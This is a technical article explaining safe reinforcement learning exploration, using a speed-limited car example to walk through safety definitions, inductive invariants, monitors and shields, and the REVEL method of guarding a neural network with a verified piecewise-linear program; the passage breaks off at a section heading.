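# Keeping reinforcement learning exploration within verified safe programs throughout training

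## What it means for every policy in training to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. Researchers have used it to play the board game Go and to control vehicles and robots. Trying actions on a physical machine can be dangerous, because the agent may cause a collision before it has learned to avoid one. *Safe exploration* is the problem of learning without causing such harm during training.

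One family of methods uses a small program, mathematically proven safe, to limit what a neural network may do while it learns. As the network improves, a better verified program replaces the old one. The central example is REVEL, a framework that Anderson, Verma and colleagues presented in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020). REVEL repeatedly puts a network beside the program, trains the network, and fits a new verified program to the result. How much such a method achieves depends on the definition of "safe" and the proof's assumptions.

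### Learning by trial and error

Take a car on a straight road. At each time step its *state* is its speed $v$, and its *action* is an acceleration $a$ between −1 and 1. The next speed is

$$v' = v + 0.1a + e,$$

where $e$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that lies somewhere between −0.01 and 0.01. The car starts at a speed between 0 and 0.1. It should reach the end of the road as soon as possible, and speeds above 1 are unsafe. This is a trimmed version of an example from Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, which also tracks the car's position; the limits on acceleration and starting speed are additions.

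A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. "Always accelerate fully" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in the speed and puts out an acceleration. Every step has a *cost*, here perhaps 1 for each step the car is still on the road. (Many papers use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The quality of a policy $\pi$ is its average total cost,

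$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \gamma^i c_i\Big],$$

where $c_i$ is the cost at step $i$, the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later costs count for less, and the average runs over everything random in the episode.

When the policy is a network, its behaviour depends on many weights. A *policy gradient* method runs the current policy for a while, uses the recorded costs to estimate how $J$ would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers $J$. It then repeats this with the new weights. Training therefore produces a long series of policies, most of them unfinished, and the agent acts in the world with each one in turn.

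A network with random initial weights may well hold the accelerator down, and full acceleration from a speed of 0.1 takes the car over the limit in about ten steps. A penalty for speeding helps little at this stage because the agent learns from it only after speeding. A penalty doesn't guarantee safety later in training either. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that an agent using the best actions it knows may still choose an unsafe one. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish between encouraging compliance, which leaves room for trade-offs, and enforcing it through a separate layer that checks each action.

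*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) accepts that a faithful simulator, where the agent can crash harmlessly, removes the need for safe exploration, but says that robotics and driving rarely have one. An agent that starts in simulation and continues to learn on the real vehicle still meets situations outside the region it knows to be safe, now with other cars and people around it.

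### Two goals, one for the end and one for the way there

Anderson and colleagues call the series of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ a learning process, and set two goals for it. Write $\mathrm{Safe}(\pi)$ for "policy $\pi$ never reaches an unsafe state". Then

$$\pi_m = \arg\min_{\pi \,:\, \mathrm{Safe}(\pi)} J(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Safe}(\pi_i)\ \text{ for all } 0 \le i \le m.$$

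The last policy should have the lowest cost of all safe policies, and every policy before it should be safe as well.

Meeting both goals is difficult, though either is fairly easy to approach alone. An agent that repeats a safe $\pi_0$ forever stays safe throughout training but learns nothing. Certifying a policy only after training can deliver a safe final policy, but it doesn't guarantee safety during the thousands of episodes that produced it.

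The second goal also covers $\pi_0$, so someone has to supply a safe policy before learning starts. In REVEL, a person writes it by hand. For SPICE, the later system that the car example comes from, Anderson and colleagues assume no prior knowledge of the environment. They therefore exempt the first policy and require only that the others keep the probability of an unsafe state below a bound $\delta$. This is a weaker sense of "safe", one of several used in the field.

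### Expectation, probability and the worst case

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank safety requirements by strength, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the formulas side by side. The most popular requirement is safety *in expectation*. It attaches a second cost to unsafe behaviour and caps the average total:

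$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_{\text{unsafe}}(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Suppose each step above the speed limit counts as 1 and $d$ is 0.1. A policy passes if it speeds for a single step in one episode out of ten, or for a hundred steps in one episode out of a thousand. Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known algorithm that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, uses a constraint of this form.

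Safety *with high probability* instead limits how often anything goes wrong at all:

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}\big] \le \delta.$$

Wachi and colleagues note that this constraint is hard to handle directly, so researchers often replace it with a stricter one on the average number of unsafe steps. This works because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this bound to humanoid and aerial robots. Over the $T+1$ time points of an episode, it assigns a penalty of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one. Without discounting, the penalties add up to the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$, so keeping their average total at or below zero keeps the probability of any violation at or below $\delta$. A policy can satisfy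 the limit on probability without satisfying the stricter limit on the average. The car that speeds for a hundred steps in one episode out of a thousand has a violation probability of 0.001, but its average number of unsafe steps is 0.1.

A policy is safe in the *worst case* sense if no sequence of events that the model allows, however unlikely, leads to an unsafe state.

Small risks add up over many episodes of training. If each policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance per episode of entering an unsafe state, 10,000 episodes will produce about ten such entries. That is too many if a single entry can wreck a robot or injure a person, so Anderson and colleagues argue for worst-case guarantees.

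Guaranteeing safety in the worst case may be impractical. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone, which cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough. Similarly, a model in which sensors may always fail leaves no useful action available. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend probabilistic methods when errors and disturbances cannot be given hard bounds. They also describe a common compromise, which is to weaken the specification so that a car, for example, need only avoid collisions for which it would be at fault.

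*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) requires every policy the agent runs, from the first episode on, to satisfy the constraint. But the constraint caps expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the cap without violating the constraint. The "high probability" in the paper's theorem refers to whether the models learned from data are close enough to the real system for the guarantee to carry over, not to whether an episode stays under the cap.

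### The worst-case model

A worst-case claim needs a list of what could happen. The *worst-case model* $P^\#$ supplies it: for each state $s$ and action $a$, $P^\#(s,a)$ is a set containing every next state that could occur. For the car,

$$P^\#(v,a) = [\,v + 0.1a - 0.01,\;\; v + 0.1a + 0.01\,].$$

At speed 0.5 with full acceleration, the next speed lies between 0.59 and 0.61. A worst-case proof must cover this whole range, regardless of which speeds are most likely. The range must include every speed that occurs in practice, but it may also include speeds that never do.

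Such a model cannot come from unrestricted trial and error. Yang and colleagues argue that without a model, the only way to find out which transitions are unsafe is to make them. The model usually comes from physics, sometimes combined with data already collected. A more cautious model includes larger sets of possible next states, which leaves fewer policies that anyone can prove safe.

With $P^\#$ in hand, "safe" has an exact meaning. Let $\mathrm{reach}_1(\pi, S)$ be the set of all states that $P^\#$ allows one step after a state in $S$, when $\pi$ picks the action. Applying the operation $i$ times gives $\mathrm{reach}_i(\pi, S)$. For a set of starting states $S_0$ and a set of unsafe states $S_U$, Anderson and colleagues define

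$$\mathrm{Safe}(\pi) \iff \Big(\bigcup_i \mathrm{reach}_i(\pi, S_0)\Big) \cap S_U = \varnothing .$$

### Proving it with an invariant

The definition covers any number of steps, and nobody can check them one at a time. The standard way round this is an *inductive invariant*, a set of states $\phi$ that meets three conditions:

1. it contains every starting state, $S_0 \subseteq \phi$;
2. the policy never leaves it, $\mathrm{reach}_1(\pi, \phi) \subseteq \phi$;
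3. it contains no unsafe state, $\phi \cap S_U = \varnothing$.

The car starts in $\phi$, every step from a state in $\phi$ ends in $\phi$, and $\phi$ contains no unsafe states. Proving that one step from any state in $\phi$ stays in $\phi$ is therefore enough to show that the car is safe at every step.

The program $a = -v$ brakes in proportion to speed. With this program, the equation for the car becomes $v' = 0.9v + e$. Let $\phi$ be the interval $[-0.1, 0.1]$, which contains the starting speeds 0 to 0.1 and no speed near 1. From any speed in $\phi$, $0.9v$ lies between −0.09 and 0.09, and the disturbance changes it by at most 0.01, so the next speed is also between −0.1 and 0.1. All three conditions hold, so the program is safe forever.

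This program is also bad at driving, because the car's speed never exceeds a tenth of the limit and decays towards zero. A program can drive much faster and still be proved safe. With $a = 0.9 - v$, the speed follows $v' = 0.9v + 0.09 + e$ and settles near 0.9. The interval $[0, 1]$ is an invariant of this program, because from a speed of 1 the next speed is at most $0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1$, and from 0 it is at least 0.08.

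One can guess the invariant for the car, but a computer has to find it for systems with more variables. REVEL uses *abstract interpretation*, which represents sets of states as simple shapes and computes how the system transforms them, producing a set that is sure to contain every reachable state. The simplest shape is a box, which has one interval per variable. *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023) gives the example of a variable that can take the values 1, 7 and 42, for which the box is the range from 1 to 42. The box also includes values that never occur, such as 3 and 11, but it leaves out none that do. If a box computed this way contains no unsafe state, no real run can reach one.

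For the car with $a = -v$, the method starts from the box $[0, 0.1]$. The first step gives $[-0.01, 0.1]$ and the second gives $[-0.019, 0.1]$. The lower end keeps approaching −0.1 but never reaches it. Analysis tools handle such endless sequences by choosing a larger box and checking whether one more step stays inside it, as it does for $[-0.1, 0.1]$.

The extra states in a box can make a proof fail. Suppose the tool keeps separate intervals for the speed and the action, without recording that the action is always minus the speed. It must then allow for a fast car that is not braking, which the program never produces. The first step now gives $[-0.02, 0.11]$, the boxes grow at every step, and after 21 steps the upper end passes 1, so the analysis fails even though the program is safe. Such failures never let an unsafe program through, but they are one reason to prefer compact *symbolic*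 programs, such as a short list of linear rules with conditions, over large neural networks when the program must be verified.

### Monitor and shield

A proof about $a = -v$ says nothing, by itself, about a network that is still learning. Two further parts connect them. The *monitor* is a test made before each action: given the action $f(s)$ that the network $f$ proposes in state $s$, does

$$P^\#(s, f(s)) \subseteq \phi$$

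hold? If so, the agent carries out the action. If not, the *shield* takes over for that step. The shield is a safe policy, here the verified program to which $\phi$ belongs.

Suppose the car's speed is 0.05 and the network proposes an acceleration of 0.3. The next speed will be between 0.07 and 0.09, which is inside $[-0.1, 0.1]$, so the monitor allows the action. If the network proposes 1 instead, the next speed would be between 0.14 and 0.16, so the monitor rejects the action and the program brakes with $a = -0.05$.

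The safety argument is again by induction. An action that passes the monitor leads to a state in $\phi$, and so does an action from the shield, by the second condition on invariants. Because the argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, a policy gradient step can change them in any way and the guarded combination remains safe without a new proof. The guarantee therefore covers every policy in training, including those whose networks perform worst.

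The monitor is overcautious. It rejected a speed of 0.15, which is harmless, only because that speed lies outside this particular invariant. Krasowski and colleagues note that, in general, a check of this sort may reject safe actions but never approves an unsafe one. With $a = -v$ as the shield, the car will never exceed 0.1, however long the agent trains. With $a = 0.9 - v$ and its invariant $[0, 1]$, the same network could learn across nearly the whole permitted range. What the agent can discover depends on the shield, which is the reason for replacing the shield as learning goes on.

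Papers use the word "shield" differently. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies it to the whole mechanism, both test and replacement, and includes designs that show the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. Other systems replace a rejected action with the nearest safe one.

### Copying one policy into another

Extracting a better program from a trained network, or a network from a program, requires one policy to learn to behave like another. This is called *imitation learning*. The obvious method is to record what the expert policy does in the states it visits and fit the learner to those records. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this works badly because a small mistake takes the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples and is likely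 to make another mistake. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states and each step costs at most 1, the extra cost over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost can reach 10.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It trains a first copy on the expert's own runs, then runs that copy, records the states it reaches, and labels each with the action the expert would have taken there. The next copy trains on the old and new examples together, and the loop repeats. If a copy of $a = -v$ drifts up to a speed of 0.5, the next copy will have an example of what to do at that speed. With enough rounds, the extra cost of the best copy is at most about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon$ is now the error on the collected states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add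 to the remaining cost if the expert then takes over. The bound grows in proportion to $T$ as long as the expert can recover quickly from the copy's mistakes. If it cannot, $u$ may also grow with $T$, and the advantage disappears.

DAgger does not guarantee safety during training, because it gathers data by running partly trained copies of the safe program, and its bound covers only average performance. Even a close copy can act unsafely in a rare state, so it needs its own monitor or safety proof.

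### What to ask of a guarantee

Methods that promise safe learning differ on three points, and it pays to ask about each of them separately.

A safety proof may establish a cap on average cost, a bound on the probability of failure, or the absence of any failure in the worst case. The guarantee may hold forever or only for a fixed number of steps. For the car with $a = -v$, the proof shows that the speed never exceeds 1, even in the worst case.

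A safety proof may apply to the finished policy, a backup program, or every policy the agent runs while it learns. The car's proof applies to the program, and it extends to every network trained alongside that program only because the monitor checks each action.

A policy is proved safe only relative to a model of the environment, and the car's proof assumes that the disturbance never exceeds 0.01. Anderson and colleagues warn that a user who describes the environment wrongly may trust a guarantee that does not hold. The effect of a wrong model also depends on the policy. The slow program, $a = -v$, would stay within the limit even if the disturbance were ten times larger than assumed. The fast one, $a = 0.9 - v$, leaves no margin, so a steady disturbance of 0.02, twice the assumed maximum, would push the car past the limit of 1 and towards 1.1.

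## REVEL: a neural network guarded by a verified program

To keep every policy in training safe, REVEL, short for "reinforcement learning with verified exploration", verifies a small program instead of the neural network. The most direct method would be to verify the network again after each change to its weights, but Anderson and colleagues rule this out because it would take far too much computation. In the published experiments, REVEL builds a new program only five times in a training run of at least 100,000 steps. In between, the learning algorithm can change the network as often as necessary.

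### The mixed policy

At every moment of training the agent runs a mixed policy $h$ with three parts: a verified program $g$, its invariant $\phi$, and a neural network $f$. It chooses actions by the rule

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^\#(s, f(s)) \subseteq \phi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The condition is the monitor, and $g$ is the shield. Anderson and colleagues call the combination *neurosymbolic*.

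In the car example, with the timid program $g(v) = -v$ and the invariant $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the monitor accepts an acceleration of 0.3 at a speed of 0.05, as before. It rejects 0.8 because the next speed would lie between 0.12 and 0.14, and the program brakes gently instead. The highest acceleration that passes at speed $v$ is $0.9 - 10v$, which is 0.9 at a standstill and 0.4 at a speed of 0.05. At a speed of 0.1, the car must slow down. The network can choose from a range of accelerations, but only while keeping the speed within a narrow band.

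Both branches of the rule keep the system in $\phi$. As Rohin Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter, $\phi$ is therefore an invariant of the whole mixed policy, whatever network it uses.

The guarantee combines a proof about $g$ with a check on $f$. The proof is completed before the agent moves and covers every state in $\phi$. The monitor performs the check just before the agent acts, and it covers only that action in the current state. No proof covers $f$ as a function, and a network that behaved well at a speed of 0.05 might do anything at 0.06, so there is no guarantee without the monitor.

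REVEL's agent runs a mixed policy in which the network, rather than the verified program, may well choose the action on most steps. The algorithm's final output is also a mixed policy, so deploying it requires installing the worst-case model, the invariant and the program along with the network. The program has its own proof and could be deployed alone, but the agent would then lose whatever the network does better.

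### Lift, update, project

REVEL starts from a program $g_0$ with a known invariant $\phi_0$ and repeats three steps. The cycle comes from PROPEL, an earlier system that also trained policies written as programs but did not deal with safety.

*Lift* turns the program into a mixed policy by training a network to imitate $g$ and putting $g$ and $\phi$ around the copy. The network then starts from roughly the program's behaviour instead of from random weights. The copy could propose something unsafe, but the monitor checks its actions like any others. *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023) explains that the lifted policy is safe even if the imitation fails to converge, because its safety depends only on $g$ and $\phi$. A NeurIPS reviewer of Anderson and colleagues' paper had objected that imitation is never exact, so the copy could do something unsafe that the program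 would not, but dropped the objection after the authors' reply and a discussion with the other reviewers.

Anderson names DAgger as a suitable imitation method. DAgger collects its examples by running unfinished copies of $g$, which must run behind the monitor or in a simulator because nothing else protects the car from them. In Shah's account, only $g$ acts while the network learns to copy it, which avoids the problem. This probably gives a less accurate copy, for the reasons Ross and colleagues describe, but an inaccurate copy doesn't threaten safety here.

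*Update* trains the network. The agent runs $h$, records the costs, and takes policy gradient steps on the weights of $f$ alone:

$$(g, \phi, f) \;\to\; (g, \phi,\; f - \eta \nabla_f J(h)),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_f J(h)$ is the estimated effect of the network's weights on the average cost. The program and the invariant do not change, so the proof still applies. REVEL leaves the program out of this step because a program with conditions generally has no usable gradient. The agent pays for this in learning, not in safety. When the shield takes over, the network's proposal has no influence on what happens next, and the step reveals nothing about whether the proposal was a good one. Learning algorithms also tend to add random variation to a network's actions so that the agent tries new things. The monitor has to test the action after that variation has gone in, since that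 is the action the car will carry out.

*Project* turns the mixed policy back into a program. Among the programs that the verifier can prove safe, it looks for the one that acts most like $h$:

$$g' = \arg\min_{g'' \,:\, \mathrm{Safe}(g'')} D(g'', h),$$

where $D$ measures how differently two policies act. The step returns $g'$ together with a new invariant $\phi'$. Only this step changes the program, and the verifier never has to analyse the network. The search for $g'$ is approximate, so the result may be some way from the best safe program. That affects performance only. The search starts from the old program and replaces it only with a verified one that is closer to $h$, so even a search that finds nothing leaves the agent with a valid proof.

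The proof for $g'$ covers only runs that begin inside $\phi'$, so it may not apply if the program changes in the middle of an episode. For example, a car rolling backwards at −0.05 is inside $[-0.1, 0.1]$ but outside $[0, 1]$, the invariant of the fast program $0.9 - v$. Changing programs between episodes avoids this problem because every invariant contains all the starting states.

### Why the program has to change

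With the timid program guarding it, the network can at best hold the car close to 0.1, a tenth of the speed limit. It can still learn that driving faster lowers the cost at every speed it has tried.

Suppose the projection step turns this into the program $a = 0.5 - v$. The car's speed now follows $v' = 0.9v + 0.05 + e$, and $[-0.1, 0.6]$ is an invariant because the next speed is at most $0.54 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.6$ from 0.6 and at least −0.05 from −0.1. At a speed of 0.05, the new monitor accepts the acceleration of 0.8 that the old one rejected. In the next round the network can try speeds up to 0.6, and a later projection may produce the program $a = 0.9 - v$.

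When the new program takes over, it has a safety proof for speeds that the agent has never driven, because the proof relies on the worst-case model rather than on data. How well the program will perform at those speeds is a guess extrapolated from slower driving, and the next round of training tests that guess.

The invariant confines the network, and the program affects this only by determining which invariant the verifier finds. The program $a = -v$ also has a much larger invariant, $[-1, 1]$, because from any speed in that range it keeps the next speed between −0.91 and 0.91. A monitor using this set would let the network drive almost up to the limit from the first episode, with the same program as a backup. Abstract interpretation, as Anderson describes it, starts with the initial states and adds those the program can reach from them, rather than looking for such a larger set. A cautious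 program reaches very few states.

Anderson's general definition of a monitor is broader than REVEL's test. The definition accepts an action if the agent could take it, follow the shield from then on, and stay safe. It would accept an acceleration of 0.8 at a speed of 0.05, because the program would slow the car down again from 0.14 without coming near 1. REVEL's test is a quick substitute that needs only one step of the model.

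Earlier shields had to be correct across the whole state space, whereas REVEL's need only cover the states that the current policy visits. Shah says this makes them easier to compute and allows them to be more permissive. The car example supports the claim that they are easier to compute. However, a shield fitted to a conservative program is about as restrictive as a shield can be, and it becomes permissive only once the program has improved.

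The permitted region can lose states as well as gain them, because the algorithm doesn't require $\phi'$ to contain $\phi$. Two descriptions of the method mention only the growth. The meta-review of Anderson and colleagues, which summarizes the conference reviewers' verdicts, praises the method for guaranteeing safety while expanding the safe set, and Shah compares the invariant to an expanding whitelist of states. When the region moves from $[-0.1, 0.6]$ to $[0, 1]$, the car gains speeds above 0.6 but loses the negative ones. At a speed of 0.05, the new monitor allows full acceleration but rejects any braking harder than −0.4 because the car might roll backwards, which is harmless and which the old monitor allowed. This loss is trivial for a car on an empty road, but on a harder task a projection could exclude states that a better policy would need.

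### A proof for T steps

The safety argument so far has relied on an invariant, which holds for any number of steps. In the experiments, Anderson and colleagues guarantee only that the mixed policy cannot violate the safety property within $T$ steps of any state in $\phi$, for some fixed $T$. Neither the paper nor Anderson's thesis gives the value of $T$.

In this version, $\phi$ is a set of states from which the program stays safe for $T$ steps, though it may leave $\phi$ along the way. If the agent is in $\phi$ and the monitor accepts the network's action, the next state is also in $\phi$, so the program could take over there and stay safe for $T$ steps. If the monitor rejects the action, the program acts instead and uses up one of its $T$ steps. After $k$ rejections in a row, it has $T - k$ steps left. The next accepted action restores the full $T$.

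The agent is therefore safe as long as the monitor never rejects more than $T$ actions in a row. After $T$ consecutive rejections, the mixed policy still uses the program's actions, but they are no longer proven safe.

The monitor can easily reject many proposals in a row. For example, a poor network might always propose full acceleration while guarded by the program $a = -v$ and the invariant $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The monitor rejects this proposal at every speed above −0.01. The program then brings the car towards a standstill, and in still air the speed never falls to −0.01, so the rejections continue until the episode ends. This is harmless here because $[-0.1, 0.1]$ is a true invariant.

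A program proved safe for only a bounded number of steps can fail after them. The program $a = 0.95 - v$ settles at a speed of 0.95 in still air, but a steady gust of 0.01 pushes the car towards 1.05. If the car starts at 0.63 in such a gust, it stays within the limit for 20 steps and exceeds it on the 21st. A verifier that checks exactly 20 steps would accept this program with $\phi = [0, 0.63]$.

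Now suppose a network runs alongside the program. The car's speed is 0.63 in a steady gust, and the monitor rejects three proposals in a row. By then the program has raised the speed to about 0.74. Even full braking cannot bring it back to 0.63 in a single step, so the monitor rejects *every* action the network could propose, including the braking that would keep the car under the limit. The program stays in control, and the car passes the limit at step 21.

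A true invariant rules out this trap, because in any state of $\phi$ the program's own action passes the monitor and leads to another state of $\phi$. A bounded proof does not guarantee that such an action always exists.

The gap matters more in practice when $T$ is short compared with an episode. In the experiments, an episode lasts at most 100 steps on six of the ten tasks and at most 200 on the other four. Every episode starts in $\phi$, so a $T$ of 200 would cover every episode in full, however often the monitor intervened. With a $T$ of 20, the later part of an episode would be safe only if no run of rejections lasted longer than 20 steps. A controller that runs all day after training has only this conditional protection, whatever the value of $T$, unless someone proves a true invariant for its program.

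### Where the first program comes from

Before the agent starts learning, REVEL needs a safe program and a worst-case model for proving that program safe. Reviewers of the paper by Anderson and colleagues asked where a user would get either. In the experiments, people built both by hand. They wrote each model from the physics of the task as a set of linear pieces, bounding curved functions such as sine with straight lines above and below.

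The first program must be safe but need not perform well. For a car that can just stay slow, it is a single line. A machine such as a walking robot falls over when it does nothing, so even a poor safe program must be a working controller, and someone has to design it and find its invariant. In *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026) place REVEL among the methods that need an explicit model and cannot handle many state variables, because they divide the state space into regions and the computation this takes rises sharply with each added variable. They say that current formal techniques struggle above ten variables. Anderson and Verma worked on both this paper and REVEL.

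Language models may take over part of this work. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two of them write the weights of small neural networks directly, without training. The language model receives the environment as code that defines the variables, the conditions under which each action is available, and the probabilities of what follows. It also receives a formal requirement, for instance that a robot have at least a 99% chance of reaching its goal without hitting anything. It then chooses a strategy and writes the network that carries it out.

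This is possible because small networks can express rules exactly. Let $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, a standard building block of neural networks. For a variable $x$ that takes whole-number values,

$$\mathrm{relu}(x - c + 1) - \mathrm{relu}(x - c)$$

equals 1 if $x$ is at least $c$, and 0 otherwise. Two artificial neurons thus test one condition, and a further neuron can join several conditions into a rule for choosing an action.

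Storm, a *model checker*, then computes the probability that the finished policy meets the requirement. It works through the whole model of what the policy can do, whereas a simulation samples only some runs. If the policy doesn't meet the requirement, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the policy's decisions, and edits the weights. An optional earlier step shows the language model the states in which its network misses the best action.

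Gross tried this on three small tasks: crossing a slippery grid, running a taxi and trading a stock. In all 18 runs, the first network the language model wrote reached the best achievable probability of success. In a separate safety test, the taxi had to complete two jobs and, until it had done so, keep at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger. All six runs ended with a policy that met this requirement.

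One of those six runs shows why the model checker matters. The first network met the requirement but chose a best action in only 37.9% of the states. After the language model corrected it against the list of best actions, that figure rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. A single wrong choice on the taxi's route can be enough to cause this. Storm detected the failure, and one round of editing repaired it. A similar weakness appeared when Gross checked six networks on three jobs after they had been written for two. Four still succeeded with probability 1, and the other two never completed the third job.

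Gross suggests that such a policy could serve as the starting point for reinforcement learning or as a safe fallback, and REVEL uses its first program in both ways. Gross's paper doesn't test either use. Its largest model has 16,496 states and its largest networks have two layers of 32 neurons, while REVEL's tasks have continuous states, such as speeds and positions, that no one can list. Someone also still has to write the model of the environment.

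For small finite tasks, though, the two methods would work well together. To check a policy, Gross's tool builds the set of all states that the policy can reach. If none of them is unsafe, this set is an inductive invariant, and REVEL's monitor could use it as $\phi$. For continuous tasks, a language model would have to write a short program of linear rules instead, and REVEL's verifier would check it like any other. The proof doesn't depend on who wrote the program, so a draft that failed the check would waste time but would never control the car.

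## REVEL: turning the trained network back into a verified program

After the first program, REVEL's projection step produces each new one, which should capture some of what the network has learned. Verifying the network itself would take too long. Anderson reports that state-of-the-art tools could not verify a single network from REVEL's tasks within half an hour. Projection therefore searches much simpler programs for one that imitates the network, moving through them in steps small enough to prove safe.

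### Programs made of linear rules

REVEL's programs are *piecewise linear*: they divide the states into regions and use one linear rule in each. Such a program is an ordered list of rules $g_1, \dots, g_n$ with conditions $\chi_1, \dots, \chi_n$:

$$g(s) = g_k(s), \qquad \text{where } k \text{ is the smallest number for which } \chi_k(s) \text{ holds.}$$

Every rule is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Every condition specifies which side of one or more planes the state must be on. The program checks the conditions in order and applies the rule for the first one that holds.

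All the car programs so far have had a single region. With two regions, a program can drive more briskly:

$$a = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \le 0.5,\\ 1.8 - 2v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The car accelerates fully up to half the speed limit, then accelerates less and less as its speed approaches 0.9. Starting at a speed of 0.05 in still air, it passes 0.8 after 11 steps. Under the single rule $a = 0.9 - v$, the car settles at the same final speed but takes 21 steps to pass 0.8.

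A safety proof has to cover both rules together, because the car moves from one region to the other. Full acceleration would be unsafe at all speeds, but from 0.5 or below it raises the speed to at most 0.61 in one step. Above 0.5 the other rule applies, and it keeps the next speed at or below 0.99, even when the current speed is 1. If the second rule were proved safe only for speeds up to 0.6, the program as a whole would not be proved safe.

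### Cutting a region in two

Anderson's thesis sets out projection as one procedure inside another. The outer one changes the regions. It starts with the current program and repeats four steps a fixed number of times:

1. Choose a region by some heuristic and cut it in two with a sampled plane.
2. Fit a safe linear rule to each half, starting from the rule that covered the whole region.
3. Put the two new rules in place of the old one and measure how closely the resulting program imitates the mixed policy.
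4. Keep this program if it is the closest so far.

Finally, the procedure computes an invariant for the best program, and the monitor uses that invariant from then on. The car's state is a single number, so a "plane" is a speed, such as 0.5. The cut changes nothing at first, because both halves start with the same rule, but it lets the two rules diverge later.

The thesis is inconsistent about what the new rules should copy. In the pseudocode, step 2 fits the rules to the network's own proposals, including those the monitor rejected, while step 3 uses the mixed policy for its comparison. In the accompanying text, both steps use the mixed policy.

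The difference affects whether the permitted region can grow. The mixed policy never leaves the old invariant $\phi$, so a perfect copy of it would never leave $\phi$ either. An analysis that works outwards from the starting states would then find an invariant no larger than the old one. For example, a network might learn to accelerate as hard as the timid program's monitor allows, which is $a = 0.9 - 10v$. This is already a linear rule, so projection could copy it exactly. The car would then reach a speed between 0.08 and 0.1 and stay there, and the new program would permit nothing that the old one did not. The region can grow only where the new program departs from the mixed policy, either because it follows proposals that the monitor rejected or because a simple rule cannot reproduce the mixed policy exactly.

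The comparison in step 3 works against such departures. In the extreme case, the network always proposes full acceleration and the monitor always blocks it. The mixed policy then acts exactly like the old program, so no candidate can imitate it better and the program stays the same.

### Fitting a rule inside a verified box

The inner procedure does the fitting in step 2. The car's rule has the form $a = b - kv$, where $b$ is the acceleration from a standstill and $k$ sets how quickly acceleration falls as the speed $v$ rises. The imitation loss could be the average squared difference between the rule's acceleration and the network's over a collection of speeds. Ordinary gradient descent would adjust $b$ and $k$ in small steps to reduce that loss, and might well end at an unsafe rule.

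REVEL prevents this by proving a whole box of parameter values safe before each step. It begins with a box large enough to contain every rule one gradient step could reach. It searches this box for unsafe rules and trims the box whenever it finds one, until abstract interpretation can prove that everything left is safe. Then it takes the gradient step. If the step ends outside the box, REVEL clips each parameter to the nearest value the box allows. The next step starts from the new rule with a new box.

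Suppose the current rule is $a = 0.75 - v$, and one step could take $k$ anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and $b$ anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. The next speed is

$$v' = (1 - 0.1k)\,v + 0.1b + e.$$

The most dangerous rule in the box eases off least and pushes hardest, with $k = 0.9$ and $b = 0.9$. It gives $v' = 0.91v + 0.09 + e$, so a steady gust of 0.01 drives the car towards a speed of about 1.11. The box fails, so REVEL has to trim it, for instance by lowering the limit on $b$ to 0.8.

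The smaller box passes, with $[0, 1]$ as the invariant. From any speed between 0 and 1, the term $(1 - 0.1k)v$ is at most 0.91, $0.1b$ is at most 0.08 and the gust adds at most 0.01, so the next speed cannot exceed 1. It is also at least $0.07 - 0.01 = 0.06$. These bounds hold for every rule in the box, so the calculation shows that infinitely many rules are safe.

Suppose the gradient step points to $k = 1$ and $b = 0.85$. The box caps $b$ at 0.8, so the result is $a = 0.8 - v$. If the fit stops here, REVEL computes an invariant for this rule alone. The next speed is $v' = 0.9v + 0.08 + e$, which is at most 0.9 when $v = 0.9$, so $[0, 0.9]$ is an invariant. At a speed of 0.05, an acceleration of 0.8 leads to a speed between 0.12 and 0.14. The new monitor therefore accepts this action, which the timid program's monitor rejected. It also lets the network accelerate fully at any speed up to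 0.79.

The examples for the imitation loss come from DAgger, which runs its unfinished copies. That was dangerous in the lift step. In projection, the copy after each clipped step is a rule from a verified box, so running it should be safe.

### Why a thin strip is enough

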